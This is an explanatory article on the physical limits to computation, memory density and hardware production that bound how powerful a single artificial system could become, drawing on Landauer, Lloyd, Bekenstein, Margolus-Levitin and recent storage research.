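# Physical limits on how powerful a single artificial system can become

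## What is being limited, and how is it measured?

A computer occupies space, holds energy, gives off heat and sends signals no faster than light, so physics limits what it can do. These limits apply to computers of every design, including artificial agents, which are computer systems that pursue goals on their own and might acquire more hardware along the way. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews what physics permits very large computers to do, starting from the point that physical constraints bind intelligent beings whatever they want and however good their technology is.

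The quantities in this subject run from about 10^-21 to above 10^50, so people compare them in *orders of magnitude*. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. On this scale, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of three and still be useful.

### Bits, energy and operations

A system with two distinguishable states holds one *bit*. Three such systems together have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 distinguishable states and hold three bits. In general, a system with N distinguishable states holds log₂ N bits, the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to N.

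*Entropy* is the part of that information which an observer does not know. Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing* gives the example of three particles whose spins each point one of two ways. Somebody who knows only the second spin has one bit of known information, and the other two bits are entropy. Known information becomes entropy when the observer loses track of it, but the sum of the two stays the same as long as the system's size and energy do. Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer wrote in Scientific American that information is destroyed when two previously distinct situations become indistinguishable. A computer destroys information whenever it overwrites a memory cell, and each lost bit releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat into the surroundings at room temperature (the Landauer limit).

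A *joule* is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and a *watt* is one joule per second. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares this figure with the megawatt-hours used to train a large AI model. The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt, or a billion watts, which would power fifty million brains.

*kT*, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature, is at the small end of the scale. It is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, and whatever stores a bit has to withstand it. A stored bit is like a ball in one of two hollows separated by a ridge of height E. The chance that heat throws the ball over the ridge is proportional to e^(-E/kT), so each additional kT of height makes this 2.7 times less likely. Sandberg puts the strength of a chemical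 bond in diamond at about 6 × 10^-19 joules, or roughly 150 kT, which explains why diamond is stable at room temperature.

An *operation* is one elementary logical step, such as changing a bit from 0 to 1. AI developers usually count in larger units. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers and takes many elementary steps. (With a capital S, FLOPS normally means FLOP per second.) Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the minimum number of bits an ordinary chip would have to erase per FLOP. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more, which the note rounds to a total of ten. Real chips switch many more than ten transistors per FLOP. A machine's measured speed can therefore differ by orders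 of magnitude depending on whether it is counted in FLOP or operations.

Some limits concern the energy a computer *contains* and others the energy it *turns into heat*, and confusing the two causes more trouble than all these units. A switch needs a certain amount of energy in it to flip quickly, but it can keep that energy and reuse it for the next flip. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that physicists in the 1950s missed this distinction. At the blackboard, they went from the reasonable assumption that a logic step involves an energy of about kT to the claim that every step must give off that much as heat. He thought the whole field was prone to such mistakes, and wrote, "All of the first answers have been misleading."

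### Three measures of power

Operations per second measure how fast a system computes, and bits stored measure how much it can remember. A third measure, kilograms produced per hour, matters because an agent that controls factories can build more hardware than it started with. A factory that weighs 1,000 tonnes and produces 10 tonnes of machinery an hour needs 100 hours to produce its own weight. If it builds a copy of itself, 100 hours is also its *doubling time*, after which both factories can produce machinery.

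None of these is a measure of intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on checkers, which has a complete solution. Once a program has that solution, its play cannot improve, however fast the computer. On harder problems, better software can achieve more with the same number of operations. Forethought therefore uses *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. Physical limits on hardware directly cap computing power, but establishing a limit on the software gain needs a different kind of argument. A system could in principle become much more capable without performing more operations per second.

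### Three levels of limit

People use the word "limit" for a law of nature and also for whatever is holding up the chip industry this year. It helps to keep three levels apart:

- **Laws of nature**, such as the speed of light and the rules of quantum mechanics. If present physics is right, no machine will ever get past these.
- **The properties of known matter.** Atoms have a certain size, chemical bonds break at a certain energy, and solids melt.
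- **Present engineering**, or what people can actually build and run today.

The chip industry has a more detailed version of this scheme. An appendix published by the National Academies uses five levels of limits that James Meindl proposed in 1983: fundamental, material, device, circuit and system. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) sorts several dozen known limits into the same five levels. The last three mostly describe chips as engineers design them, so one level can cover all three when the question is how powerful machines could ever become.

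The levels can differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, even for a one-kilogram computer. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated that quantum mechanics allows such a computer about 5 × 10^50 operations per second if all of its mass is available as energy for computing. In that state, it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and switches by the usual electromagnetic forces, Lloyd's figure is roughly 10^40 operations per second.

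For present engineering, Forethought gives about 10^13 FLOP per joule. If a kilogram of such hardware draws one kilowatt, it performs 10^16 FLOP per second. Even at a thousand elementary operations per FLOP, that is only 10^19 operations per second, about 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling for ordinary matter and more than 31 below the one set by quantum mechanics. The quantum mechanical ceiling therefore leaves tens of billions of times more room for growth than the ceiling for ordinary matter.

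The middle figure does not describe a workable machine either. If each of those 10^40 operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A real machine has to respect every limit at once, so the lowest one caps its speed. A very high limit on speed is therefore a poor guide by itself to how fast any machine will run, and Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach his limits.

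People can also easily assign a limit to the wrong level. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the Abbe diffraction limit ties the smallest spot they can print to the light's wavelength. With the industry's 193-nanometre lasers, the smallest feature should have been about 69 nanometres, but Markov recounts that manufacturers used those lasers for chip generations from 45 nanometres down to 14. One of their methods was to distort the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. This obeyed the laws of optics but dropped the assumption that a stencil has to look like the picture it makes.

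Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The industry's roadmap once predicted that processors of the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 gigahertz (ten billion clock ticks a second), but they ran at 3 to 4. Heat was a large part of the reason. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it used so much power in so little space that it would have needed awkward cooling. No law of nature forbids 10 gigahertz, but overheating was a practical obstacle.

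### What counts as one system

Asking how powerful a single system can become requires a definition of "single system", because otherwise anyone could raise the total by adding another computer. A workable definition is that a *single system* consists of parts that exchange information fast enough to act on one plan. Sharing an owner or running identical software is not enough. For example, a thousand space probes with the same instructions are separate systems if light takes years to travel between any two of them.

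"Fast enough" needs a yardstick. Sandberg proposes a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

The ratio of the time a signal takes to cross a system to the cycle time of one of its parts gives the number of steps that part completes while the signal crosses. In a human brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at about 100 metres per second, which takes a millisecond. A nerve cell's cycle also takes about a millisecond, so the ratio is around 1. For a 1999 microprocessor, it was between a hundredth and a thousandth, so a signal could cross the chip in a small fraction of a clock cycle.

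A system can count as single even if its ratio is above 1. In Lloyd's ideal kilogram, which fills one litre, each bit could flip about 10^10 times before a signal crossed from one side to the other, yet we would still call it one computer. The brain's parts also work faster than the whole. Nerve cells take milliseconds to act, while the mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg explains the difference by a division of labour in which low-level parts do most of the work quickly on their own and slower, higher-level parts intervene when needed.

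A system therefore counts as single if signals can cross it quickly enough to coordinate its plan, even if its individual operations are much faster. For example, a signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel between two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth. The data centres form one system if they jointly manage a supply chain and revise their decisions every minute, but they have to work separately if the task is to steer a machine that must react within a millisecond. Under this definition, being a single system is a matter of degree and depends on the task. This is a little untidy, but a sharper line would be arbitrary.

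### Where the limits come from

John von Neumann suggested in a 1949 lecture that every elementary step of a computation must give off about kT of heat. In 1961 Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, attributed the heat to the steps that discard information. A year later Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. Critics objected that arguments of this type misinterpret the quantum relation between energy and time, but his figure is close to Lloyd's, which has a sounder derivation and is less than three times higher. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein, in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*, used a thought experiment with a black hole to argue that a region of given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*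 (1992) started from known matter and gave estimates for computers and factories whose working parts are molecules. Sandberg drew on much of this work in 1999 for computers the size of planets, and Lloyd's paper on a one-kilogram computer followed in 2000.

Writers on AI later took up these results, at first mainly to answer the idea that a self-improving machine could improve forever. Yampolskiy cites Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd to support the claim that no future hardware will escape such limits. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes the limits in its equations for recursive self-improvement, where they cap how fast a facility can erase bits, how much information its memory can hold and how fast it can compute. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same physics to the throughput of language models, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes the energy that computation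 requires among several theoretical approaches to the limits of machine intelligence. Forethought asked instead how much room the limits leave. Its answer is many orders of magnitude, most of them well short of what Lloyd's kilogram would allow.

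## How much could one kilogram of matter compute at the very most?

Lloyd's ceiling of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second applies to an imagined one-kilogram, one-litre computer whose builders have perfect control over every particle in it. By his calculation, the same machine could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Its maximum speed depends only on its energy, while its memory also depends on its volume.

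### Energy limits speed

To perform an operation, some part of a computer has to move from one state to another that is detectably different. Physicists call two quantum states *orthogonal* if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as it can with the 0 and 1 of a good bit. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998 that moving from any state to an orthogonal one takes a time of at least

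t = h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. Lloyd writes the same formula as πħ/2E, where ħ is h divided by 2π.

A quantum state with one definite energy behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to that energy, and it never becomes a different state. A state that does change is a combination of several energies, and it changes because their hands turn at different rates. It becomes orthogonal to its starting state when the hands, each weighted by its share in the combination, cancel out exactly. For an average energy E, the fastest combination gives half the weight to zero energy and half to 2E. One hand then stands still while the other makes half a turn to point the opposite way, which takes h/4E. The proof shows that no other combination with the same average energy cancels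 sooner, so h/4E is the minimum time.

Physicists already had a similar limit based on the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. But a system with little energy on average can still have an enormous spread, so the earlier limit allowed such a system to compute very fast. The new theorem rules this out by using average energy to limit the speed.

A system that flips back and forth between two states can therefore make 4E/h changes per second. Margolus and Levitin found that a long sequence of different states runs at most half as fast, so that one extra joule adds no more than 3 × 10^33 steps per second. Lloyd uses the higher rate, because simple logic operations can work as flips. He takes the energy from E = mc², which gives 9 × 10^16 joules for one kilogram:

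4 × (9.0 × 10^16) / (6.6 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

Dividing the work among more parts does not raise this total. If a million logic gates share the energy, each gets a millionth of it and runs a million times more slowly.

### Entropy limits memory

The more states a system can be in, the more bits it can hold, so its memory is largest when its entropy is largest. To estimate this maximum, Lloyd treated the kilogram as if it had all turned into thermal radiation filling the litre. Radiation with that energy in that volume has a temperature of 587 million kelvin and an entropy of about 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so this entropy is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

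The builders of the working computer would know its exact state at every step, so the state would not be random and the computer's entropy would be zero. The thermal calculation only gives the number of states they have to choose from.

Nobody knows every kind of particle that could exist at such temperatures, but this hardly affects the result. The memory grows only with the fourth root of the number of particle types, so ten thousand times as many types would increase it by a factor of ten.

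### Errors and heat

Even a very good machine makes errors. Correcting one leaves a useless bit that records what went wrong, and the machine has to expel that bit along with some heat. Lloyd assumed that it does this by radiating at its own temperature. A cube with ten-centimetre sides has a surface area of 0.06 square metres, through which such radiation can carry about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The machine performs 5 × 10^50 operations per second, so it can correct at most about one error per ten billion operations.

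At that error rate it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would need fresh energy at the same rate, using up the equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd took this as a clear sign that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the speed limit allows.

### From parallel to serial

With 2 × 10^31 bits sharing 5 × 10^50 operations per second, each bit flips about once every 4 × 10^-20 seconds. Light takes 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross ten centimetres, so each bit flips about 10^10 times during one crossing, and each region must complete billions of steps before it can receive anything from the far side. Lloyd calls such a machine highly parallel. It suits problems that split into independent pieces but is poor at problems in which every step needs a result from another region.

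Compressing the machine makes it more serial because signals have a shorter distance to travel. Its energy and total speed stay the same, but fewer bits share the operations, so each bit flips faster, which partly offsets the shorter travel time. By Lloyd's formulas, a machine one ten-thousandth as wide is only ten times less parallel.

The compression ends when the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. It could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but it would hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 terabytes, which an ordinary data centre can store. A signal would travel around the hole in less time than a bit takes to flip, so every bit could respond to every other bit at each step, making the computation completely serial.

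To use a black hole as a computer, its builders would have to encode the program in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation it gives off as it evaporates. This assumes that black holes preserve information, which was uncertain when Lloyd wrote. He estimates that a one-kilogram hole lasts about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for some 10^32 operations.

Lloyd has since become more doubtful. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out that a black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits of storage, so errors would soon fill the memory. With the figures above, the machine would have to make fewer than about one error in 10^16 operations. They call this apparently intractable even for very small black holes. Decoding the radiation may also be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

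### The Bekenstein bound and Bremermann's limit

Lloyd's black hole stores exactly as much as Jacob Bekenstein's bound allows. According to the bound, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a sphere of five centimetres' radius, this gives about 10^42 bits, nearly eleven orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's 2 × 10^31. The two figures are compatible. Bekenstein's is a ceiling for anything that could possibly fill the sphere, while Lloyd counted the states of one particular filling, hot radiation. If R is instead the radius of the one-kilogram black hole, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^16 bits, the same as Lloyd's figure.

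It is less clear what "hold" means here, because the bound is strictly about entropy. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested it on messages, where information has an exact definition. They modelled a stationary sender and a receiver whose acceleration causes it to pick up noise. The amounts of ordinary and quantum information that get through obey the bound. A weaker form of quantum information, the "zero-bit", obeys it only if the model restricts the sender as well as the receiver. The usual reading of the bound passed this test for the ordinary bits of a computer memory.

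Hans Bremermann's limit on processing speed is usually written as mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram. This is slightly below the rounded figure in his 1962 conjecture and exactly a quarter of Lloyd's 4mc²/h. The agreement with Lloyd is partly luck, since physicists have largely disputed Bremermann's derivation, according to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field. Bremermann used the limit to show how little brute force can achieve. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) recounts his point that even a processor with the mass of the Earth, handling 10^75 bits per second, would be too slow to search the roughly 10^3010 possible black-and-white patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 cells.

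The 2009 paper also argues that gravity replaces Bremermann's limit with an absolute one of about 10^43 bits per second, whatever the machine's mass. Lloyd's kilogram would exceed that limit by a factor of about fifty million. An earlier paper, *Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle*, suggests a way to reconcile the numbers. It derives a limit of roughly 10^86 per second squared on the number of bits multiplied by the square of the rate at which each one flips. A machine with a single bit could then flip it 10^43 times a second. A machine with 10^16 bits could perform about 10^51 operations per second in total, close to Lloyd's figure for a black hole. The limit of 10^43 therefore makes sense for one bit, but not for a machine with many bits working at once.

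### How much of the mass counts?

Lloyd's speed requires all of the kilogram's mass to be available as energy for computing. In an ordinary computer, nearly all of that energy remains in the atomic nuclei and isn't used. Releasing all of it would mean destroying the protons and neutrons, whose total number stays the same in every reaction physicists have observed. Lloyd mentions this conservation rule but sets it aside because a black hole could violate it by forming and evaporating.

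Margolus and Levitin note that if a system cannot go below some minimum energy, E should be measured from that minimum. This sets a stricter limit for a computer that must remain made of atoms. Its energy cannot fall below the rest energy of those atoms, so E includes only the energy above those 9 × 10^16 joules.

Chemical bonds give an idea of how much energy a one-kilogram machine could put into its logic. Breaking all of the roughly 10^26 bonds in a kilogram of diamond, at 6 × 10^-19 joules each, would take about 6 × 10^7 joules. With a round figure of 5 × 10^7 joules, the speed formula gives 3 × 10^41 operations per second. This assumption is generous because a machine that put all of this energy into its logic would have no intact bonds to hold it together.

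Lloyd reached his figure of 10^40 for ordinary matter by multiplying roughly 10^25 bits, one per nucleus, by 10^15 operations per bit per second. The theorem gives that rate for an energy of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), which Reilly and Lloyd cite as the typical energy of a covalent bond in biological molecules. The diamond figure is about thirty times higher because it is based on stronger bonds and more of them. This difference is small compared with the gap between either figure and 5 × 10^50.

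| One kilogram as | Energy counted (joules) | Operations per second | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling one litre | 9 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Black hole | 9 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Diamond, all bond energy | 5 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^41 | – |
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | about 10^6 | 10^40 | 10^25 |

Small systems already reach the theorem's limit for the energy they use. In the quantum computers that Lloyd describes, each bit is the spin of one atomic nucleus, and it flips as fast as its energy in the magnetic field permits. These computers are slow only because that energy is tiny. At the other extreme, he treats a collision of two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator as a computation. Each operation takes about 10^-29 seconds, and the collision lasts long enough for roughly ten thousand. Nobody can program such a collision, though, and controlling such energies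 is the part of Lloyd's scheme for which no method exists.

Markov objects that such limits are too loose to matter to anyone who builds computers. He reports that Lloyd's bound would allow 150 more years of exponential progress in chips, while industry forecasts at the time were for 10 to 20. Lloyd himself calculated 250 years, assuming a doubling every two years. Lloyd would have little reason to disagree with Markov's objection, since he never offered the number as a forecast. The ceiling for ordinary matter is ten orders of magnitude lower, but it is also far too high to serve as a forecast.

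### Does the theorem limit computing at all?

A more basic objection is that Lloyd's speed limit assumes every operation has to take the computer to an orthogonal state. The theorem limits only how quickly a system can reach such a state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that operations do not have to reach one.

His design adds a row of quantum bits that serves as a step counter. In a normal computer, the counter would be at one definite step at a time. Jordan spreads it out as a broad wave that covers about as many steps as the whole program contains, and adds idle steps before and after the program to make room for it. As the wave moves along the row, it always overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier. By the time it has passed over the whole program, the machine has gone through only about three mutually orthogonal states, however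 long the program is. The time of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order because their timings are linked. In his worked example, a measurement at the end has at least an 88 percent chance of finding the finished result.

The number of operations per unit of energy therefore has no upper limit in this model, which is a weaker result than unlimited speed. With interactions of fixed strength, Jordan's machine runs longer programs at the same speed or more slowly, while the energy it needs falls faster than the speed does. Raising the speed without limit at constant energy would require the forces between neighbouring bits to grow with the length of the program. It is not known whether another design could avoid this, or whether such a delicate wave could survive noise.

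Jordan himself thinks it unlikely that the universe permits unlimited computing speed. He expects limits from other sources, such as how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. If a litre holds 10^25 atoms, light takes about 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds to travel from one to the next. An operation involving two neighbouring atoms cannot be faster than that, so the kilogram can perform at most roughly 10^43 operations per second. Even if Jordan is right, the ceiling for ordinary matter rises by only about three orders of magnitude.

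Physicists who model black holes as quantum circuits encountered the same assumption. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, showed that if a large black hole performs its operations one after another, each operation must change its state only slightly, so Lloyd's argument does not apply. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) adds that some theoretical models of black holes exceed Lloyd's bound. His figure of 5 × 10^50 is therefore safest to read as a limit on how many distinct states a kilogram can pass through in a second. It also limits the number of operations per second in any machine whose operations each produce a clearly different state, as they do in all ordinary computers.

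Other work suggests that many machines would fall well short of the limit. A system can pass through distinct states without computing anything useful, as a pendulum does, and a computer also needs a control mechanism that applies the right operation at the right time. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, compares this mechanism to a puck that slides along a track and triggers an operation each time it travels its own length. The puck's energy grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the rate of operations takes four times the power. Woods proves that the rate grows only with the square root of power for every computer whose control mechanism behaves classically. With a control mechanism in suitable quantum states, the rate can grow almost in proportion to power, and he shows that programmable machines of this type are possible in theory. Unlike Jordan, he assumes that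 each operation leads to an orthogonal state.

The theorem has held up well. Chau (2023), in *α>(ε) = α<(ε) For The Margolus-Levitin Quantum Speed Limit Bound*, gave an elementary proof of its exact form for states that are only partly distinguishable. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit. A system with some chance of being in each of its possible states cannot reach it, which rules out every object in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero. *Approaching the Quantum Speed Limit in Quantum Gates with Geometric Control* (2025) extends the theorem from single states to complete logic gates, which must work for every input, and finds that only some gates can run at full speed. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, derives a related limit on how quickly a measurable quantity can change.

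## How much memory fits into ordinary matter?

A cubic centimetre of diamond contains about 1.8 × 10^23 atoms, so a solid memory with one atom per bit would hold roughly 10^23 bits per cubic centimetre. The hot radiation in Lloyd's ideal computer would hold about 100,000 times more, but nobody knows how to contain it. Real memories need several atoms per bit, because bits too close together disturb each other and a machine has to be able to read them.

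### From flash chips to neutron stars

Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) reports that a flash memory chip developed with Sandisk has 332 layers of cells and holds 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. Kioxia claims this is the industry's highest density for flash memory that stores four bits in each cell. If the chip is 30 to 40 micrometres thick, which is typical for chips in stacked packages, it stores about 10^15 bits per cubic centimetre. Each bit then occupies the space of more than 100 million atoms.

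In 1959 Richard Feynman proposed storing each bit in a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms. Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues, in *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*, tested a flat version at room temperature, storing each bit as the presence or absence of one extra silicon atom on a silicon surface. The extra atoms hardly ever settled on the closest neighbouring sites, which showed that they interact at that distance. Each bit needed a patch of at least 5 × 4 surface atoms to stay independent of the others, so Feynman's spacing was about right.

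Later atomic memories are denser, but they operated at low temperatures. Kalff (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, stored 8,000 bits as gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms that is stable up to 77 kelvin, at a density of 502 terabits per square inch, or 0.8 bits per square nanometre. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) reports 1.36 bits per square nanometre in a 24-bit array at 4.5 kelvin. Its designers could have reached 1.70 but chose a lower density to make the array easier to rewrite.

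All of these memories are single layers on top of a thick crystal. On a wafer half a millimetre thick, 1.36 bits per square nanometre comes to less than 3 × 10^15 bits per cubic centimetre, about three times the density of flash. Layers stacked one nanometre apart would reach 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, but the microscopes that read these memories scan a needle over a bare surface and could not read the buried layers.

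DNA stores data in three dimensions. A base pair has about 64 atoms and encodes two bits, or about 32 atoms per bit. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the density at about one bit per cubic nanometre, or 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. SciTechDaily's *DNA Storage Record Broken* (2012) gives a theoretical maximum of 455 exabytes per gram, which corresponds to two bits per nucleotide of single-stranded DNA.

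Laboratories have come within a factor of about 2,000 of that maximum. A team from Columbia University and the New York Genome Center reached 214 petabytes per gram, according to Oman Observer's *Scientists store 214 pentabytes [sic] of data in a gram of DNA*. This is about 3 × 10^18 bits per cubic centimetre of dry DNA, extrapolated from a much smaller sample. Much of the shortfall comes from keeping many copies of each strand so that the data survives losses during reading.

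Complete storage systems are even less dense. TechRadar reports that Atlas Data Storage aims to fit 13 terabytes into a drop of water. For a drop of 0.05 cubic centimetres, that is 2 × 10^15 bits per cubic centimetre, only about twice the density of the flash chip. In 2025, Chinese researchers demonstrated a DNA cassette tape that could in theory hold petabytes per metre, but Tom's Hardware notes that they wrote very little data to it in tests.

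Drexler proposes storing data densely on a tape made of a single long molecule. Its backbone is a chain of carbon atoms, and on one side of the chain each carbon carries either a hydrogen atom for 0 or a fluorine atom for 1. The bare molecule uses three atoms per bit, which Freitas calculates as 26 bits per cubic nanometre. Sandberg cites Drexler's estimate of around 10 atoms per bit, which allows for packing and reading devices, and converts it to about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. This figure is rough, since ten atoms per bit at the full density of diamond would give nearly four times as much. Nobody has built such a tape. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a one-kilogram molecular memory to hold several moles of bits, where one mole is 6 × 10^23.

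Denser matter exists in dead stars. In a white dwarf, gravity squeezes atoms until their nuclei sit in a lattice surrounded by a gas of electrons. Sandberg suggests using two isotopes of carbon as 0 and 1, which would allow up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre. He gives an upper bound of 10^40 for neutron star matter, assuming a few particles per bit and a density of 10^17 grams per cubic centimetre. Atomic nuclei have a density of only about 2 × 10^14 grams per cubic centimetre, and at that density one bit per particle gives roughly 10^38. Both ideas are speculative, because white dwarf matter would explode without the pressure that holds it together, and most of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, which has no fixed structure to write on.

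| Storage medium | Bits per cubic centimetre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flash chip (2026) | 10^15 | Working chip |
| DNA, best laboratory result | 3 × 10^18 | Extrapolated from a small sample |
| DNA, 32 atoms per bit | 10^21 | Theoretical maximum |
| Atomic memory on silicon, layers 1 nm apart | 10^21 | Only single layers exist |
| Fluorinated-polymer tape, about 10 atoms per bit | 5 × 10^21 | Design on paper |
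| White dwarf matter | 10^29 | Speculative |
| Neutron star matter | 10^38 to 10^40 | Speculative |

Drexler's tape is between six and seven orders of magnitude denser than flash. Flash capacity doubles about every three years, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). At that rate, closing the gap would take about 67 years, if the trend could continue that long. Even the tape would be far below the Bekenstein bound.

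### Why a stored bit needs an energy barrier

Each vibration of the atoms that store a bit is a small attempt to cross the barrier of height E between its two states, and succeeds with a chance of about e^(-E/kT). With f attempts per second, the bit survives on average for

t = e^(E/kT) / f

and the barrier it needs for a given lifetime is

E = kT × ln(f × t)

Suppose a bit has an attempt frequency f of 10^12 per second and should last for a time t of about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. Then f × t is 10^21, and its natural logarithm is 48, so the barrier has to be about 48 kT high.

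A barrier that preserves a bit for 10^9 seconds on average is too low for a large memory. If 10^21 bits each last that long, 10^12 of them flip every second. To expect only one error in 30 years, each bit has to last 10^21 times longer. The natural logarithm of 10^42 is 97, so the barrier rises to 97 kT, which is 4 × 10^-19 joules or 2.5 electronvolts at room temperature. A carbon-carbon bond in diamond takes about 3.7 electronvolts to break, so ordinary chemistry can provide such a barrier.

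The silicon atoms that Bennewitz and colleagues used as bits have an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, which is also 48 kT. Their attempt rate is 10^13 per second, ten times the rate in the example, so each atom should jump once every two to three years. In practice, dirt settling on the surface would spoil the data before heat did.

Error correction lowers the energy barrier a memory needs. Storage devices add spare bits from which they can reconstruct damaged data. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) assume that a device can comfortably repair one wrong bit in 100,000. If so, the 30-year memory needs a barrier of only 60 kT, however many bits it has. For magnetic bits, which make about 10^9 attempts per second to cross the barrier, de Vries and colleagues calculate 63 kT for a million years and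 70 kT for a billion.

They also built a medium of tungsten lines sealed in silicon nitride, heated it to 473 kelvin for about an hour, and saw no damage. Heat speeds up the jumps, so by their formula this test was equivalent to more than a million years at room temperature. The formula assumes that a bit fails in a single jump over a barrier that stays the same at every temperature, which is not true of all materials. Cosmic rays can also cause errors because they can deliver far more than 2.5 electronvolts, so even a memory with high barriers would need some error correction.

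### Keeping bits is cheap, but reaching them is not

A high barrier takes no power to maintain, just as a ball at the bottom of a hollow needs no energy to stay there. Idle memory must use energy only to correct bits that flip. Even with the low barrier of 48 kT, 10^21 bits produce 10^12 errors per second, and erasing these errors releases a minimum of about 3 nanowatts of heat. With a barrier of 97 kT, this heat is practically zero. A real machine would use much more energy to search for errors, but it could search slowly. Idle memory can therefore fill a large volume without overheating, and its capacity grows in proportion to that volume.

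Present devices use more power than this when idle, but mostly for other reasons. Unselected flash chips in a stack used to draw tens of milliamps while they waited for commands. Kioxia reduced this to hundreds of microamps by automatically putting the chips' circuits to sleep, which did not affect the stored bits. Today's storage media also wear out, and copying the data to new ones every few years takes significant energy. The 2023 paper *Ultralong-term high-density data storage with atomic defects in SiC* notes that optical storage uses no energy when idle, but that writing in several layers or colours takes over 100 nanojoules per bit. This is about 250 billion times the energy of a 97 kT barrier.

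Reading and writing do not scale as easily as storage. If all the connections to a block of memory pass through its surface, doubling its width gives it eight times the capacity but only four times the connections, so reading all of it takes twice as long. Signals also have further to travel. More connections inside the block would help, but their wires would take up space that could hold bits.

Very small bits are slow to read because their signals are weak, and the reading device has to stay on each bit until its signal stands out from the noise. Bennewitz and colleagues read their silicon memory at about 120 bits per second. At that speed, one needle would need about 10,000 years to read a square centimetre. They calculated that noise would allow up to 10^7 bits per second, which would cut the time to about six weeks. An array of 1,000 needles working at that faster speed could finish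 in roughly an hour.

Molecular memories would have the same trade-off between capacity and access. Freitas describes a block one micrometre wide that contains three metres of Drexler's tape, holding 10^10 bits. The tape fills 40 percent of the block, and the rest is for read heads, spools and housing. Because the tape moves at 30 centimetres per second, a bit at the far end can take ten seconds to arrive. A block of the same size made of tiny sliding rods would give direct access to every bit and could deliver all its data in about a millisecond, but it would hold only 10^7 bits, a thousandth as many.

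Heat limits how many blocks can be active at once. Each block of rods uses about 50 picowatts during reading or writing. A cubic metre contains 10^18 blocks, so running them all at once would release about 50 megawatts. When idle, the same cubic metre would need almost no cooling. Adding memory in the middle of such a machine increases its capacity immediately, but the new memory can run at full speed only if the extra heat can be removed.

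### Memory limits present AI chips

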